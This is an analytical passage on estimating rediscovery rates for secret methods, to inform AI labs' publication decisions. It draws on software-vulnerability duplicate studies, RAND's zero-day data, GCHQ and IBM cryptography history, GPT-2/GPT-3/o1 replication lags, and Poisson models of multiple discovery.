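Vulnerability studies record few rediscoveries after the developer releases a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw that is already public. Statisticians call this kind of incomplete observation censoring. If a flaw is fixed in a week, the records can't show that someone would have found it in month six. Some of the early clustering that Herr and colleagues report could therefore result from quick fixes.

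Atefi and colleagues allow for this by measuring, for each week after the first report, the fraction of flaws not yet fixed that somebody rediscovered that week. This fraction still falls. For stable Chromium, their fitted curve drops from about 2 percent in the first week to about 0.4 percent by the thirteenth. They conclude that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

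The mixture of easy and hard discoveries described in the previous section can also make the rediscovery rate fall across a population of flaws, even if the rate for each flaw is constant, because the easy ones are rediscovered first. A team that has held a method for a year and has good reason to think no rival has found it should therefore lower its estimate of the current rediscovery rate.

Another possible explanation is that something prompts several people to look in the same place at once. Atefi and colleagues suggest that finders may notice flaws soon after a programmer introduces them, but they didn't test this. They also considered whether reporters were hoarding flaws to claim higher rewards for stable releases, and found no reward policy that would make this worthwhile. For an AI method, a new model or a striking paper might draw several teams to the same idea. If the team's idea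 came from a paper that much of the field read last month, the risk of rediscovery is probably highest in the next few months.

### A secret stock followed over time

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had data much closer to the publication problem. RAND, the research organisation that published their study, obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group that they call BUSBY. An exploit is code that takes advantage of one or more flaws in software, and the software's makers did not know about these flaws when BUSBY found them. The records run from 2002 to 2016, so Ablon and Bogart could see how long the flaws stayed secret.

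Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checks its stock of vulnerabilities at regular intervals and discards any that others have found and made public. With a yearly check, the median loss was 5.76 percent of the stock, which RAND's summaries give as 5.7. With a check every 90 days, it was 0.87 percent. When they treated all 14 years as a single interval, the loss was about 40 percent. They point out that people on either side of the argument over secrecy could pick the interval that supports their position.

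The 40 percent understates the chance that somebody finds a given flaw within 14 years, because BUSBY found many of the flaws late in the period and outsiders had only a few years to find those. To correct for this, Ablon and Bogart estimated a survival curve from the 127 exploits with usable dates and a clear status. On this curve, outsiders had found a quarter of the exploits after 1.5 years, half after about 5 years, and three-quarters after 9.5 years. The average life was 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

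These results roughly fit a constant rediscovery rate. A constant rate with a mean of 6.9 years would put the quarter, half and three-quarter points at 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years. The only noticeable difference is that the early losses came somewhat faster than this.

However, the two headline figures disagree. A mean life of 6.9 years at a constant rate implies that outsiders find 13.5 percent of the remaining stock each year, more than twice the 5.76 percent that Ablon and Bogart report. The difference probably comes from how they calculated each figure. The lower one is a median across years that varied a great deal, and its denominator includes flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code and flaws whose status nobody could establish. The survival estimate leaves out both groups. It seems the better basis for a rediscovery rate because it accounts for how long outsiders had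 to find each exploit, but a cautious forecaster would try both figures.

Herr and colleagues criticise the RAND sample for being small and secret. The 127 dated exploits amount to about nine a year, and outsiders can't check or repeat the analysis because RAND published little more than summary statistics. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that all their data came from one source and that the results apply only to similar collections, which they think include those a sophisticated state might hold. BUSBY also withheld an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because they were too sensitive.

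The study records only public discoveries, which is a more serious problem for anyone worried about rivals. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the flaw still counted as undiscovered. Ablon and Bogart think the overlap between two secret collections could be higher than what they measured, because both groups may use similar techniques, or lower, because such groups don't search for many flaws in the same target. AI companies also keep useful training methods secret, so a base rate built from publications will tend to make rediscovery look slower than it is.

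### Turning the figures into rates

Herr and colleagues describe their results as the share of flaws rediscovered within a year and contrast them with RAND's 5.8 percent. The comparison is misleading because their study counts duplicates among reported flaws during the time each took to fix, while the RAND study tracks a secret stock of flaws from year to year, so only the RAND study directly gives an annual rate. The kinds of flaws also differ, because BUSBY collected those it could exploit, whereas bug trackers contain anything someone thought worth reporting.

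With some assumptions, the share of flaws that are rediscovered can still give a rough monthly rate. In stable Chromium, reporters rediscovered 8.63 percent of flaws, and the average flaw took 81 days to fix. That is about 8.6 rediscoveries per 100 flaws in 22 flaw-years of exposure, or a rate of 0.033 a month. This calculation assumes a constant rate, but the rate falls in the weekly figures. If it kept falling along the fitted curve, the chance of rediscovery over two years would be roughly half what a constant rate implies, though this is a long extrapolation from 13 weeks of data.

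The table applies each base rate to a method with a useful window of 24 months, using the formula from the previous section and ignoring absorption lag.

| Base rate | Chance of rediscovery within 24 months | Acceleration from publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, median yearly loss of 5.76% | 11% | 22.6 months |
| RAND, mean life of 6.9 years | 25% | 20.8 months |
| Chromium, falling rate | about 25% | about 20 months |
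| Chromium, constant rate | 54% | 16.7 months |

The choice of class changes the chance of rediscovery by a factor of five but the acceleration by only about a quarter, because all four rates are low enough that a rival would probably go without the method for most of the two years. The choice matters more for methods with longer useful lives. Over ten years, even the two RAND figures, which come from the same study, give accelerations of 91 and 63 months.

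### How the US government weighs rediscovery

The US government makes a similar decision whenever one of its agencies finds a software flaw that could be useful for spying. It can tell the software's maker, who will fix the flaw, or keep it secret and use it. Officials from several agencies weigh these options in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* notes that attacks such as WannaCry and NotPetya drew attention to the risk that others will use the same flaws against unpatched computers.

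Under the charter that the White House published for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017, officials consider how likely hostile actors are to discover a flaw or learn of it in other ways, such as theft. They weigh this against other factors, such as how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. A high chance of rediscovery counts in favour of disclosure, because other people may soon be able to exploit a flaw that the government has left open.

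It is unclear how much good numbers would help. The first version of Herr and colleagues' study applied its duplicate share to an estimate of the National Security Agency's stock of software flaws. They cut this from the revision and concluded that they could make no strong claim about such a stock, because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws it contains. The closest thing to direct evidence is the Shadow Brokers' leak of a set of the agency's tools. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already found one, and the software's maker had patched it. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but five flaws are far too few to rely on, and nobody knows what share of the stock they represent. The other four became public through the leak, without anyone rediscovering them.

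People who agree on the rediscovery rate can still disagree about whether to disclose a flaw. Ablon and Bogart explain that a low rate may justify keeping a flaw secret, since others probably won't find it. But someone who considers the consequences of an attack severe enough may want the government to disclose any flaw with a real chance of rediscovery. Publication decisions likewise depend on the harm per month as well as the rediscovery rate.

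A high chance of rediscovery also favours publishing a safety method, but for a different reason. If the government keeps a software flaw secret, rediscovery is dangerous because attackers can use the flaw while it remains unfixed. Disclosing the flaw leads to a fix, which eventually makes it useless to both attackers and the government. Publishing a safety method gives it to rivals permanently, so the chance of rediscovery matters to an AI team only because it makes secrecy less effective.

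### Duplicate discovery with AI tools

All these studies use data from before AI systems became good at finding software flaws. In 2026, several maintainers of widely used software reported receiving many duplicate reports, though none has published a systematic count.

In *Re*, a May 2026 message to a security mailing list, Samba developer Douglas Bagnall estimated that people report "maybe a third" of the file-sharing software's valid security bugs more than once, the only numerical estimate available. He was replying to a Red Hat engineer who had seen several independent groups with language models report the same flaws during the embargo period, the weeks in which developers prepare a fix before making a flaw public. The engineer offered this as a reason to treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. In Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing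 List*, Linus Torvalds complains of "enormous duplication" on the Linux kernel's security list, which he attributes to different people finding the same things with the same tools.

A third is well above the 12.7 percent in Herr and colleagues' data, and above even Android's 21.9 percent. But it is one developer's impression of one project, and Bagnall gives no figure for Samba before language models. Duplicate shares already varied sixfold between projects in 2017. Even if Samba's share has risen, the reason may be that many more people are looking for bugs, each as likely as before to find a particular one. The three accounts make an increase likely but don't show how large it is.

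Bagnall also remarks that each invalid report is invalid in its own way. If that is typical, AI tools find the same real flaws but make different mistakes. This is roughly what one would expect if the duplicates reflect something about the software and not just shared tendencies of the models.

Shared tools make discoveries less independent, which affects the calculations with several rivals. Ablon and Bogart had already observed that even a deeply buried flaw could have a high rate of rediscovery if researchers use the same techniques. If five AI companies use similar models to generate research ideas, one company's discovery is evidence that the others are close. A team can partly check for this by asking how it came up with its method. If a commercially available AI system suggested the idea after a few ordinary questions, the team should assume that a rival could get the same suggestion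 and that historical base rates will be too low. If the idea came from years of unusual work, the older figures are more relevant.

### What carries over to AI methods

The pattern of waiting times probably carries over to AI research better than the rates themselves. In both software datasets, some flaws are rediscovered quickly and many others are not rediscovered for years, and there is no obvious reason for AI research to be different. The number of people looking probably matters in both fields. Many skilled people are paid to look for ways to cut training costs, just as they are for flaws with large bounties, but few may be working on anything similar to a tool for checking a model's honesty.

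These rates could be too high or too low for AI safety methods. As Shevlane and Dafoe argue, software flaws are generally easier to find than research insights. Everyone who looks for flaws in Chrome searches the same code, and automatic tools can test it millions of times a day, while a training method may need an expensive experiment to show that it works. These differences would make AI rediscovery slower. But vulnerability studies count only the same flaw or a functionally identical one. For AI safety methods, a different method that does the same job also counts as a rediscovery, so the time to rediscovery is shorter than a strict count of duplicates would suggest.

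Rediscovery rates may also change differently over time in software and AI. Testers tend to find the easy flaws in a piece of code first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. In AI, new chips, models and papers keep making old problems easier, so the rediscovery rate for a method can rise. Neither the constant RAND rate nor the falling Chromium rate accounts for such a rise.

The software figures also need adjusting for the number of searchers. They give the chance that *anyone* reports a flaw, and for stable Chromium the potential reporters included more than a thousand outsiders. The figures are therefore closest to the time until any group first rediscovers the method. Using them for one particular rival would greatly overstate its chances unless that rival does most of the relevant research. When only five or ten laboratories can do the work, even the time to the first rediscovery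 depends heavily on what those laboratories are doing.

The two halves of the example team's method need different starting estimates. For the control technique, the RAND range of 11 to 25 percent over two years is a defensible first guess, because few groups may be working on it. For the training saving, a figure closer to the 54 percent from Chromium, or above it, seems more realistic, because every rival wants cheaper training and has many ways to get it.

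## Base rates from secret research and withheld AI systems

The vulnerability records usually don't show how long rediscovery would have taken, because the flaw was fixed first. Researchers can measure the full delay when an organisation keeps a discovery secret and outsiders later make it independently. Few such cases are public, and the best documented come from cryptography, where agencies have strong reasons to keep discoveries secret.

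### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s, cryptographers assumed that two people could not communicate secretly over an open line unless they already shared a key, so armed forces had to manage enormous quantities of keys. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the assumption seemed too obvious for anyone to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about a phone line on which the listener adds noise. The noise hides the caller's voice from anyone tapping the line, but the listener can subtract it because he knows what he added. The two need no shared secret because the listener takes part in the scrambling.

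In January 1970 Ellis circulated an internal proof that written messages could work in a similar way. He had no practical method and left the search to colleagues who knew more number theory. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes, P and Q, and sends the product N to the sender. The sender writes the message as a number M and sends back the remainder after dividing M^N by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M, while an eavesdropper would first have to factorise N.

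Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly presented the general idea in June 1976, 77 months after Ellis's proof. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA algorithm in April 1977, 40 months after Cocks. RSA lets the recipient choose the exponent, while Cocks's method always uses N, a difference Ellis calls superficial. The gap is harder to measure for a third method, which lets two people agree on a key by exchanging numbers. Malcolm Williamson wrote it up inside GCHQ in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published it, but he had thought of it much earlier. Depending on when he had the idea, the gap could be anything from three months to almost three years.

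The two lines of work seem to have been independent. According to the US Department of Defense, Diffie and Hellman did not know of GCHQ's work, which the agency did not officially disclose until 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

Nobody knows how many people were looking for public-key encryption. Ellis credits three inventors inside GCHQ, and Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* credits six outside it. Both numbers are far smaller than the 1,297 outsiders who reported flaws in stable versions of Chromium. Neither group of inventors needed rare data or a large computing budget, so the delay was almost entirely because people hadn't had the idea.

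The estimate also depends on what counts as an equivalent method. Schneier on Security points out that GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman introduced along with public-key encryption. Someone who cared mainly about signatures would conclude that GCHQ never had the important part. GCHQ also missed a public scheme from 1977 based on the knapsack problem, although that scheme proved weak.

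### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) discloses that the design team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In this attack, an analyst encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Comparing the two messages in a pair cancels out the unknown key, so the analyst can follow how their difference changes at each step of the cipher. Some changes are more likely than others, and with enough pairs the analyst can use them to work out the key.

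The IBM team designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis but kept the attack secret after discussions with the National Security Agency. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography. Coppersmith names ten developers, and several consultants helped them.

Outsiders took well over a decade to rediscover the attack, even though the complete DES algorithm was public and researchers recovered several of its design rules by studying it. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 to break the original version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Papers by Shamir and his colleague Eli Biham soon followed. The gap is therefore 14 years to the first partial rediscovery and 16 to publication.

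The rediscovery rate doesn't look constant in this case. Nobody published any of these ideas for 14 years, and then several researchers arrived at them within about two years. FEAL may have helped by giving them an easier target, and they may also have learned from each other. A team that has seen no sign of rediscovery for years could likewise lose its lead quickly if the field changes.

### The secrets that are missing

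These cases come from a very selective record. Ellis explains that agencies normally reveal cryptographic secrets only when secrecy has clearly stopped being useful. This is often after outsiders have published the same method. If outsiders never find a method, the agency may have no reason to disclose it, and the longest waits never enter the sample.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose outsiders take 20 years on average to repeat a secret discovery, with the same chance of success each year, and historians hear only about discoveries repeated within 25 years. The historians would hear about 71 percent of the discoveries, and the average wait for those would be only 10 years.

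Some short waits before rediscovery are also missing from the record, because an agency that loses its lead after three months has little to boast about and may never claim to have had one. Secret rediscoveries by other agencies are missing as well. Schneier on Security notes that outsiders don't know whether the National Security Agency had public-key cryptography before learning of it from others. If it did, the first rediscovery may have come years before Diffie and Hellman's.

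Averaging the gaps to get a base rate would therefore be unwise. They do show that a useful idea can stay out of public view for years when few people are looking for it. If Ellis's idea, Cocks's algorithm and differential cryptanalysis had each been useful for only 24 months, outsiders would have gone without them for the whole period. All three stayed useful for much longer, which made the secrecy more valuable.

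### GPT-2

AI companies rarely keep a system completely secret. They usually announce it and withhold some of what others would need to rebuild it, so these cases mostly show how long rivals take to work out what was withheld.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of the model but held back the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the results. The main ideas were public from the first day, but rivals had to supply their own data, engineering and computing power.

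About six months later, in August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released a model of the same size (*OpenGPT-2*). Gokaslan and Cohen, the two Brown students, had never worked on language models before. They adapted the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and barely changed its training settings. Google provided the computing power, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices.

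The students had to guess more about the dataset, because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its text and their several attempts to get more details failed. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most test datasets, despite the differences in training text.

Six months is only the time until a full-size copy became public. Earlier that August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though not necessarily at full size. None had released a full-size model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions a student in Munich who built a replica and decided against releasing it after talking to other researchers. It also reports that OpenAI mostly could not find out how far replication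 efforts had got. A team relying on public releases would have overestimated how much time it had.

One public replication can also save other groups the work of rebuilding what was withheld. Facebook used the students' dataset for its language model RoBERTa. In early 2023, the dataset was the most downloaded of 20,000 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Withholding an ingredient may therefore protect it only until the first capable group rebuilds it and shares the result.

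### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. According to Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months.

Both figures are correct, because the delay depends heavily on which rival is measured and at what stage. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but published it a year later, so an observer who relied on papers would have measured 19 months instead of seven. Meta's replica, OPT-175B, was slightly worse than GPT-3, but researchers could apply to download it. Its date matters more to someone worried about how many people can get such a model, while Gopher's matters more to someone worried about the strongest competitor.

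The main obstacle also varied between developers. For most, it was getting enough computing power, followed by finding people with experience of training large models. Cottier puts the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million (90 percent interval $5 million to $33 million) and the whole project's computing at $49 million. Google and DeepMind already had the money, staff and data, but did not know that such a large model would be so useful until they saw GPT-3.

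Missing details delayed weaker groups more. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by two months. EleutherAI never managed a full replication. These estimates fit the earlier point that withholding code does little to slow the strongest rivals.

Waiting also made it cheaper to train a model like GPT-3. OPT-175B's final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, partly because newer chips were more efficient. Falling costs are one reason the rate of rediscovery in AI can rise over time.

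Cottier also estimates how long rediscovery would have taken without publication, which is the estimate needed for a publication decision. If OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws (the regularities that predict how much models improve with size), he thinks another developer would have discovered one or the other within about 6 months (90 percent interval 1 to 18). If 6 months is the median and the rate of rediscovery is constant, publication gives an acceleration of 8.1 months over a 24-month window. The software base rates in the previous section gave between 16.7 and 22.6 months.

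Six months seems short for the model itself. DeepMind, one of the best-equipped developers, needed seven months to produce Gopher even with the GPT-3 paper to work from. Someone might have found the scaling laws sooner, since that takes smaller experiments, or might already have been close to a comparable model. Cottier acknowledges that the evidence is weak and that many of his conclusions rest on logical arguments and intuition. The upper end of his range may be a safer estimate for a result that depends on a bet nobody else has yet made.

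### From o1 to today's open models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. It withheld the training details and hid the full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI presented comparable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek had previewed its model in November, 69 days after o1.

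Much of what both companies needed was already public. Researchers had known for years that language models do better when they reason step by step, and in February 2024 a DeepSeek paper on mathematics introduced the training algorithm later used for R1. Both companies also had strong base models. They still had to find out which kind of training worked, and both reported success with fairly simple methods that reward correct final answers, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had suspected were behind o1. Finding the right idea therefore seems to have limited their speed more than data or computing power did.

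It is hard to say how soon the two companies would have found the approach without o1. DeepSeek's earlier work suggests it was already heading in that direction. But both companies knew from September that the approach could work, and OpenAI had been developing it for some time before the announcement. The 130 days are therefore better evidence of how fast rivals can follow a strong hint than of how long OpenAI could have kept its lead by saying nothing.

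More recent figures compare open-weight models as a group with closed models as a group. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure combines many test results into a single score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

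In September, Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months using a different method, fitting trends to the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla advocates for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. The most recent figures, from 3 December 2026, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

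The lag varies by skill, which the average doesn't show. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag than the average for computer security tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A team could look for the lag in the skill its method improves, but even that lag would not measure how long rivals would take to rediscover the method.

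### Why a performance lag is not a rediscovery time

A lag measures how long another model took to reach the same score, whatever methods its developer used. Each new model combines hundreds of changes, and a developer can make up for a missing method with more data or a larger training run. So rivals could match the example company's performance in four months and still lack its control technique after four years.

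Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This can transfer a skill without revealing how the original developer produced it. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were using distillation without permission, according to the Japanese outlet @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Nobody has shown how much distillation affects the four-month lag. If it contributes at all, the lag is shorter than the time rivals would need to discover the methods themselves.

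Release dates add noise in both directions. @IT reports that open-model developers are taking longer to release weights after announcing a model, so some developers have the capability months before the public does. Closed developers also use their models internally before release.

Announcements probably distort these base rates the most. A rival has to decide that searching for a method is worth the money, and an announcement removes much of the doubt. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source tools.

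Public-key cryptography allows a rough comparison of secret and public research. GCHQ took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's algorithm, while public researchers took ten months to go from Diffie and Hellman's presentation to RSA. Both groups already knew the goal was worth pursuing, but the public presentation reached far more mathematicians than an internal GCHQ paper could. By Ellis's own account, the rate of discovery inside GCHQ was practically zero before he read the Bell report, because nobody was trying. The report contained no number theory, but it showed him that secrecy without a shared key was possible.

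A simple model divides rediscovery time into the time before a rival starts searching and the time the search takes. Suppose a rival would take 18 months on average to start looking for the method in the running example and another 6 months to find it, with each stage ending at a constant rate. Rediscovery would then take 24 months on average. If the company announces its 20 percent saving but keeps the method secret, the rival starts looking at once and takes only 6 months on average. Using the gap between announcement and rediscovery to estimate how long rediscovery would take without an announcement would therefore give an answer 18 months too short.

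Over a 24-month useful window with no absorption lag, publishing the full method would speed up the rival by 16.9 months if nobody outside the company suspected the saving. If the company had already announced the saving, publication would add only 5.9 months, because the announcement would have provided about two-thirds of the speedup. A team that plans to withhold a method should therefore also decide how to handle press releases, benchmark scores and prices when it makes that plan.

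The need for computing power has the opposite effect. Developers of open models often have smaller budgets than the leading closed developers, so they may understand a method long before they can afford to use it at scale. A well-funded rival would be faster. This difference in budgets matters a lot for methods that only work in very large training runs, but much less for methods a rival can test on a small model over a weekend.

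In the running example, the AI cases suggest that rivals would take several months to rediscover the training saving once they know it exists. The control technique is closer to the cryptography cases if few people are looking for it and the company keeps quiet. Rediscovery could then plausibly take several years, although a public demonstration of unusually good control could shorten that considerably.

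The table compares each gap with the likely rediscovery time for a similar method that its owner neither published nor announced.

| Case | Dates | Gap | What set the pace | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea | January 1970 to June 1976 | 77 months | Ideas | Too short, because secrets that nobody repeated are missing |
| RSA algorithm | November 1973 to April 1977 | 40 months | Ideas | Too short, because Diffie and Hellman had published the goal |
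| Key exchange | August 1976 or earlier to November 1976 | 3 to 34 months | Ideas | Too short if measured from Williamson's write-up |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 to 1990 | About 16 years | Ideas | Unclear, because both unrepeated secrets and secret rediscoveries are missing |
| GPT-2, public replica | February to August 2019 | 6 months | Data and computing power | Too short for the ideas, which were already public |
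| GPT-3, better model | May to December 2020 | 7 months | Knowing that scale would pay off | Too short, because DeepMind knew of GPT-3 |
| GPT-3, replica | May 2020 to May 2022 | 23 months | Computing power, then expertise | Too long for rivals with large budgets |
| o1 | September 2024 to January 2025 | 4 months | Ideas | Too short, because OpenAI had announced the approach |
| Open models | From January 2026 | About 4 months | A mixture | Probably too short for an unusual method, but too long for a cheap one that rivals are already seeking |

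## Counting the groups working nearby

Base rates describe how quickly people repeated other discoveries. A team also knows something about its own case, namely who is working on the same problem now, and can turn this into a rediscovery rate in three steps:

1. List the rivals with the skills, tools and motive to find such a method.
2. Estimate how often each of them produces a method of this kind.
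3. Multiply by the chance that any one of those methods would be equivalent to the team's.

Suppose the team in the running example counts six groups working on cheaper training, and each produces a new method every four months. Together they produce 1.5 a month. If each new method has a 1-in-12 chance of giving the same saving, the rediscovery rate is 1.5/12, or 0.125 a month. The median wait is ln 2/0.125, or 5.5 months, and there is a 5 percent chance that none of the six finds an equivalent within two years.

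A university group that would publish the method belongs in the separate calculation for other groups' papers. A rival that lacks the skills today counts if it could acquire them while the method is still useful, for example by hiring two people from a laboratory on the list.

The output figure and the chance of equivalence have to refer to the same kind of method. If the team instead counted every training paper, at one a month from each group, the chance of equivalence should fall to 1 in 48, leaving the rate at 0.125. The team can quickly check whether its guesses are consistent by doing the estimate both ways.

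The chance that another group's method would do the same job is the hardest input to estimate, because the team has to imagine methods that don't exist yet. The team could take an older method of the same kind and count how many of the next 24 methods from other groups did the same job as that one. If two did, the estimate is 1 in 12, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 27 percent. The count will probably be too low, because researchers tend to work on something else once they have read about a method.

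Errors in the inputs multiply. If the number of groups, their output and the chance of equivalence are each 50 percent too high, the true rate is 0.037 a month and the median wait is about 19 months. As a rough check against the software figures, six groups with this output would match the constant Chromium rate of 0.033 a month if the chance of equivalence were 1 in 45. A team that prefers 1 in 12 should be able to explain why it expects equivalence to be more likely than that.

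### When six groups count as fewer

The calculation treats the six groups as independent, but research groups rarely are. All six may have read the same discouraging paper in 2024 and concluded that the approach doesn't work. Staff who move between laboratories take their hunches with them. Shared tools also make discoveries less independent, as they do when people search for software flaws.

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that all six groups share an assumption that rules the method out. To keep the average combined rate of rediscovery at 0.125 a month, the rate must be 0.208 if they don't share it. The median wait then rises from 5.5 to 8.6 months, and the chance that nobody finds the method within two years rises from 5 to 40 percent. Over six months, the six groups are as likely to find the method as about 4.5 independent groups, but over two years they are only as likely to find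 it as 1.8. The longer the team waits without seeing a rediscovery, the more likely the groups are to share the assumption.

Isolation leads groups to try different things. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews research on the First World War, which cut German scientists off from journals and conferences on the Allied side. Each year of the war, the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike. The mathematician Persi Diaconis recalled that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could help with. A rival that reads different papers and hires from different universities therefore searches more independently, but is probably less likely to find an equivalent method. The team should keep such a rival on the list but lower the estimated chance that its method would be equivalent.

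### Groups that nobody can see

The list will also be incomplete. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) observed that historians usually know only about the scientists who made a discovery, not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. With AI companies, outsiders may not even know about those who succeeded, as with the unreleased replicas of GPT-2.

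A team can estimate the total number of groups by asking two well-informed people to list them separately, then checking how many names appear on both lists. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations, marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If one person names six groups and the other names five, with four in common, the estimated total is 6 × 5/4, or 7.5. At the same output and chance of equivalence, the rediscovery rate rises to 0.156 a month and the median wait falls to 4.4 months.

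This works best if the two people have different sources. If both rely on published papers and conference gossip, they will miss the same secretive groups and the total will be too low. Someone who recently left a large laboratory could help, within the limits of their confidentiality agreement. Large companies may also have several teams that could find the method, so even a complete list of companies can undercount the teams.

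### Lists of multiples

The count assumes that discoveries depend on how many people are in a position to make them. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas supported this idea in 1922 with a list of about 150 multiples, discoveries that two or more people made independently. Merton later studied 264 multiples. He argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his boldest version, from 1961, which holds that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once need a special explanation. By his account, his hypothesis was itself a multiple, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries.

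By 1963 Merton was also stressing that discovery is inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, have to work on a problem before someone is likely to solve it in a given time, and counting the groups working nearby is an attempt to estimate that number.

Lists of multiples can't supply it, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy collects studies that include these and finds multiples to be uncommon:

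- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, about 2.5 percent of projects met this fate.
- In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein model in a shared database, two or more teams independently worked out 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.
- The US patent office ruled on competing claims to the same invention for about 0.02 percent of the patents it granted.

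Clancy assumes, for the sake of argument, that the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2 to 3 percent a year. At that rate, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody does so within 20 years. A rate of 2.5 percent a year is about 0.002 a month, one-sixtieth of the rate in the example. The six groups would produce this lower rate only if the chance of equivalence were about 1 in 700.

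These averages include many ideas that nobody else was pursuing. Clancy finds that multiple discovery is relatively common among ideas that people know will be big. A rate well above the academic average is therefore reasonable for the training saving, while the rate for the control technique could be much closer to that average.

### Modelling multiples as chance

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a model in which multiples arise by chance. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get no hands, some get one, and some get several. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen when each is unlikely but there are many opportunities. If the expected number of discoverers is μ, the probability of exactly k discoverers is

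P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one and 264 get two or more. Of the 632 apples that at least one hand reaches, 264 (42 percent) are multiples.

The psychologist Dean Simonton applied the same Poisson distribution to historical multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person or group. The number of rediscoveries also follows this distribution if they occur at a constant rate, with the mean μ equal to the rate multiplied by the time. At 0.125 rediscoveries a month, the expected number reaches 1 after eight months.

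If groups search independently, a team that has just found a method should expect a 63 percent chance, or 1 − e^(−1), that at least one other group will find it too, because the team's own success doesn't change how many others will succeed. The 42 percent is the share of discoveries with more than one discoverer. The figure for discoverers is higher because each multiple discovery has several of them. A historian who goes through a list of discoveries will therefore see a smaller share of multiples than a typical discoverer should expect.

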